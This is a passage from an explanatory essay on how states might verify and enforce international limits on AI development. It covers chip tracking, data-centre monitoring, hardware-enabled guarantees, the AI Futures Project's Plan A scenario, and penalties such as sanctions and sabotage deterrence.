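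Other states could check these declarations against sales records, because few companies design the chips and only a handful of factories can make them. They could also look for buildings and power lines from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of American sites with what companies had announced, and finds that the two do not always match. Public information is not enough by itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its list of over 500 machines covers only 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence.

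American officials have hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI chips they suspected of heading illegally for China, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). A less secretive method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted computer at a known location. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and visits by inspectors as established but invasive. It also recommends using export controls to test methods that a treaty might need later.

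Chip smuggling makes an honest declaration harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are, so it might be unable to prove that it had no secret data centre even if it sincerely wanted an agreement. He favours either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

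### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and leave gaps in monitoring between visits. The strictest form of audit, which would combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet feasible.

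Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, since a limit on training would normally still let companies serve their customers. Training requires chips to exchange much more data. Chips answering users' questions send out mostly text, while those training a model together must keep exchanging corrections to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, a full set of corrections is a terabyte. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending one set would take about 28 hours, which would make ordinary training impractically slow. But researchers have developed training methods that exchange much less data, and nobody knows how well these would work for the largest models.

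Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that recorders on the centre's external links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the centre itself, though recording its internal traffic would be harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using such recordings as raw evidence. A separate computer would then repeat a random sample of the recorded jobs to check that they gave the recorded results. If it repeated one job in a thousand, a company that hid 5,000 forbidden jobs among the honest ones would have less than a 1 per cent chance of going undetected.

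The computer that repeats the jobs has access to everything in them, so whoever controls it could steal the company's secrets. Engineers might be able to limit leaks to about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a trillion-parameter model, but only a few seconds to copy a sentence from a general's query or the main idea of a new algorithm.

Another proposal is to wipe the chips' memory at intervals, so that a secret training run cannot build on its earlier work. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines how such parts might fit together and invites critics to look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. In 2026, inspectors can count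 chips and visit buildings, but researchers are still working on a cheat-proof way to check what the chips are computing.

None of this covers chips a state has hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that develops a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, then uses it for a large training run on declared chips. Reviewing the training code and data might catch the large run, but there would be nothing to review if the state did that run in secret too.

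### Hardware that reports and hardware that prevents

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose using hardware to check and enforce limits on AI. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. This processor could report the chip's activity in a form that other states could verify, leaving them to decide how to respond. Alternatively, it could block forbidden jobs, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. States would have to jointly sign any change to the rules.

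Prevention sounds stronger, but Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably make for a more stable agreement. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each of two states and winning the race be worth U, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it does not, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Neither state gains by breaking it if

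U(1 − p)q < 1.

If U is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as q is below 0.74. When the other side finds out at once and responds in kind, q should be close to 0.5.

Suppose one state secretly finds a way to disable the controls on its own chips. If the controls only report forbidden work, the other state can start racing as soon as it notices, because its own chips will run anything. If the controls prevent forbidden work, the other state's chips stay locked while the cheater pulls ahead, and the cheater can refuse to sign the change that would unlock them. Preventive controls therefore raise q in the case that matters most, when one state has disabled them.

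A weakness of reporting is that if the agreement collapses, both states have large stocks of unrestricted chips and can race very fast. Aarne and Petrie accept that prevention would be better if a few hours of cheating could decide the contest, which they do not currently find plausible. Preventive hardware also gives warning, because a state that wanted to leave the agreement openly would first have to manufacture new chips.

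The figure of 0.74 is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and a small head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the limit in their main example would fall to 0.61. A leader that expected an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent, or if its rival offered it better terms.

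The states would also have to trust the hardware. Some experts suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and China would look for similar sabotage in these devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor and its own case, with one case inside the other. The chip would run only if both processors agreed. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices, but only a 10 per cent chance if 100 had been doctored, and a single doctored device might be enough to smuggle out a finished model.

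The full design is still a proposal. Nvidia's engineers could hardly build a new mechanism into its chips before the Feynman generation, which the company does not expect to release until 2028. Inspectors could add seals, cameras and network recorders to existing data centres sooner.

### Plan A

The fullest plan for using these methods is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, describes what its authors think governments should do, and they do not predict that governments will do it. An American president proposes the deal to China in the late 2020s. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, sets out the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

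1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and put inspectors in the factories.
2. They trace the existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres. The authors expect to find about 98.5 per cent of them.
3. They move these chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can monitor the other's work.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together.
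5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the scenario this takes until about 2040, but the pause can last longer.

Companies would have to publish what happens in their research data centres, while their customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers publication to periodic audits because a company could more easily fool a few officials, or wait until they leave, than fool every rival firm and foreign government reading its logs. He estimates that the first round of monitoring equipment would cost under $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the equipment is one or two years from being ready.

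In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate, because there is less time to respond to a breakout. Plan A lets chips accumulate but gives each side the means to destroy the other's new ones if the deal collapses. For example, the chips could stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Or China could build its new data centres in Canada and the United States could build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war.

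In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by hiding a project beneath a hydroelectric dam, with computing power equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million by then, or 400 times as many. Kokotajlo argues that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months without a deal, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear the present race more. This is a good argument for making the deal, but it is less reassuring about whether the deal would last, since the open projects would be holding back while the hidden one would not.

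The plan puts the hidden project's chance of winning below 10 per cent and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might sign the deal just to slow the Americans down, with a secret project as a bonus. Another objected that somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which counting chips would not prevent. AI Futures Project staff answered that the plan tries to slow progress in algorithms and relies on more chips for most of its growth. Alexander concedes that once a few scattered computers are enough to train a dangerous model, neither side will be able to rule out cheating.

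Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. This is Fearon's bargaining problem, and better monitoring would not solve it.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to critics who see the chip register as a step towards tyranny. The worry is reasonable if the rules ever cover personal computers, but Kokotajlo estimates that 99 per cent of the computing power that matters is in large data centres, so the rules need not go beyond those.

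A simpler version might be ready sooner. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes skipping the new hardware and giving auditors full access to the main AI companies. That would still leave Kokotajlo's worry that auditors could be fooled. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would not commit either side to a limit.

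Kokotajlo gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and even then he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. He now thinks it would have been better to start with American regulation and invite China to match it. The plan is mainly about superintelligence. Auditors in a data centre could confirm that a model was below the ceiling, but they would not see what an army did with it.

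### What could follow a violation

The simplest penalty for breaking a limit on AI development is for the other side to resume its own development. This needs no institution, and nobody can veto it. Aarne and Petrie's reporting agreement depends on this threat, but Gan found that it is hard to believe when the danger is great, which is also when the agreement matters most.

Withholding chips would penalise a state that broke an agreement without restarting the race. Sellers could stop deliveries and, if the chips were built to need renewable licences, could also disable those already delivered by refusing to renew them. This works only against a state that depends on foreign chips, and China is already trying to make its own. States might also refuse to buy chips that a rival could switch off.

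Plan A lets each power switch off the other's new chips, so that dependence isn't one-sided, but a power that did this would expect to lose its own chips in return. The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that a government would accept that loss once much of its economy ran on AI. Kokotajlo wants the penalty to be that severe, so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute. He admits that if the United States announced a rapid push for superintelligence that was probably safe, the other powers might not dare to use the penalty and might let the push go ahead. Davidson would rather let software improve but restrict the number of chips, which would leave fewer to destroy.

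For smaller offences, Kokotajlo suggests tariffs and other ordinary diplomatic pressure. Sanctions are easy to adjust and unlikely to start a war, but they are a weak deterrent when a state could gain a lot by cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model, suppose that the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the cheat's chance of winning is 75 per cent. Cheating is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.35. To deter it, sanctions would have to take away more than a third of the agreement's value to the cheat, and a state that expects to dominate the world will not expect the sanctions to last.

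An international agency could at least establish who had cheated. A draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give such an agency wide powers to investigate. The treaty's *Research Restriction Verification* would place the agency's auditors permanently inside some high-risk organisations. Its *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections* would allow inspections of suspected sites and protect whistleblowers who report hidden chips or secret training. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable, since a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme when satellites had not.

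The agency would have no army, so the great powers would still have to punish violators, as they did over Syria's chemical weapons. It would also face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an auditor who could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted military one might learn what a country's military was working on. The draft treaty keeps as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but governments would have to trust the auditors not to leak it.

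*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would disable its project. They would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, could bomb data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing for dominance. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that something like it already exists.

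Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a mistaken strike could start the very war that sabotage is meant to prevent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government would have to guess when a rival's AI research had become intolerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce deaths, but the attacked state might still retaliate. Milder sabotage is safer but may only delay the project.

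Sabotage would also make verification harder. A government that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to hide them, and its rivals could pick targets from the list of sites that it would have to declare under an arms agreement.
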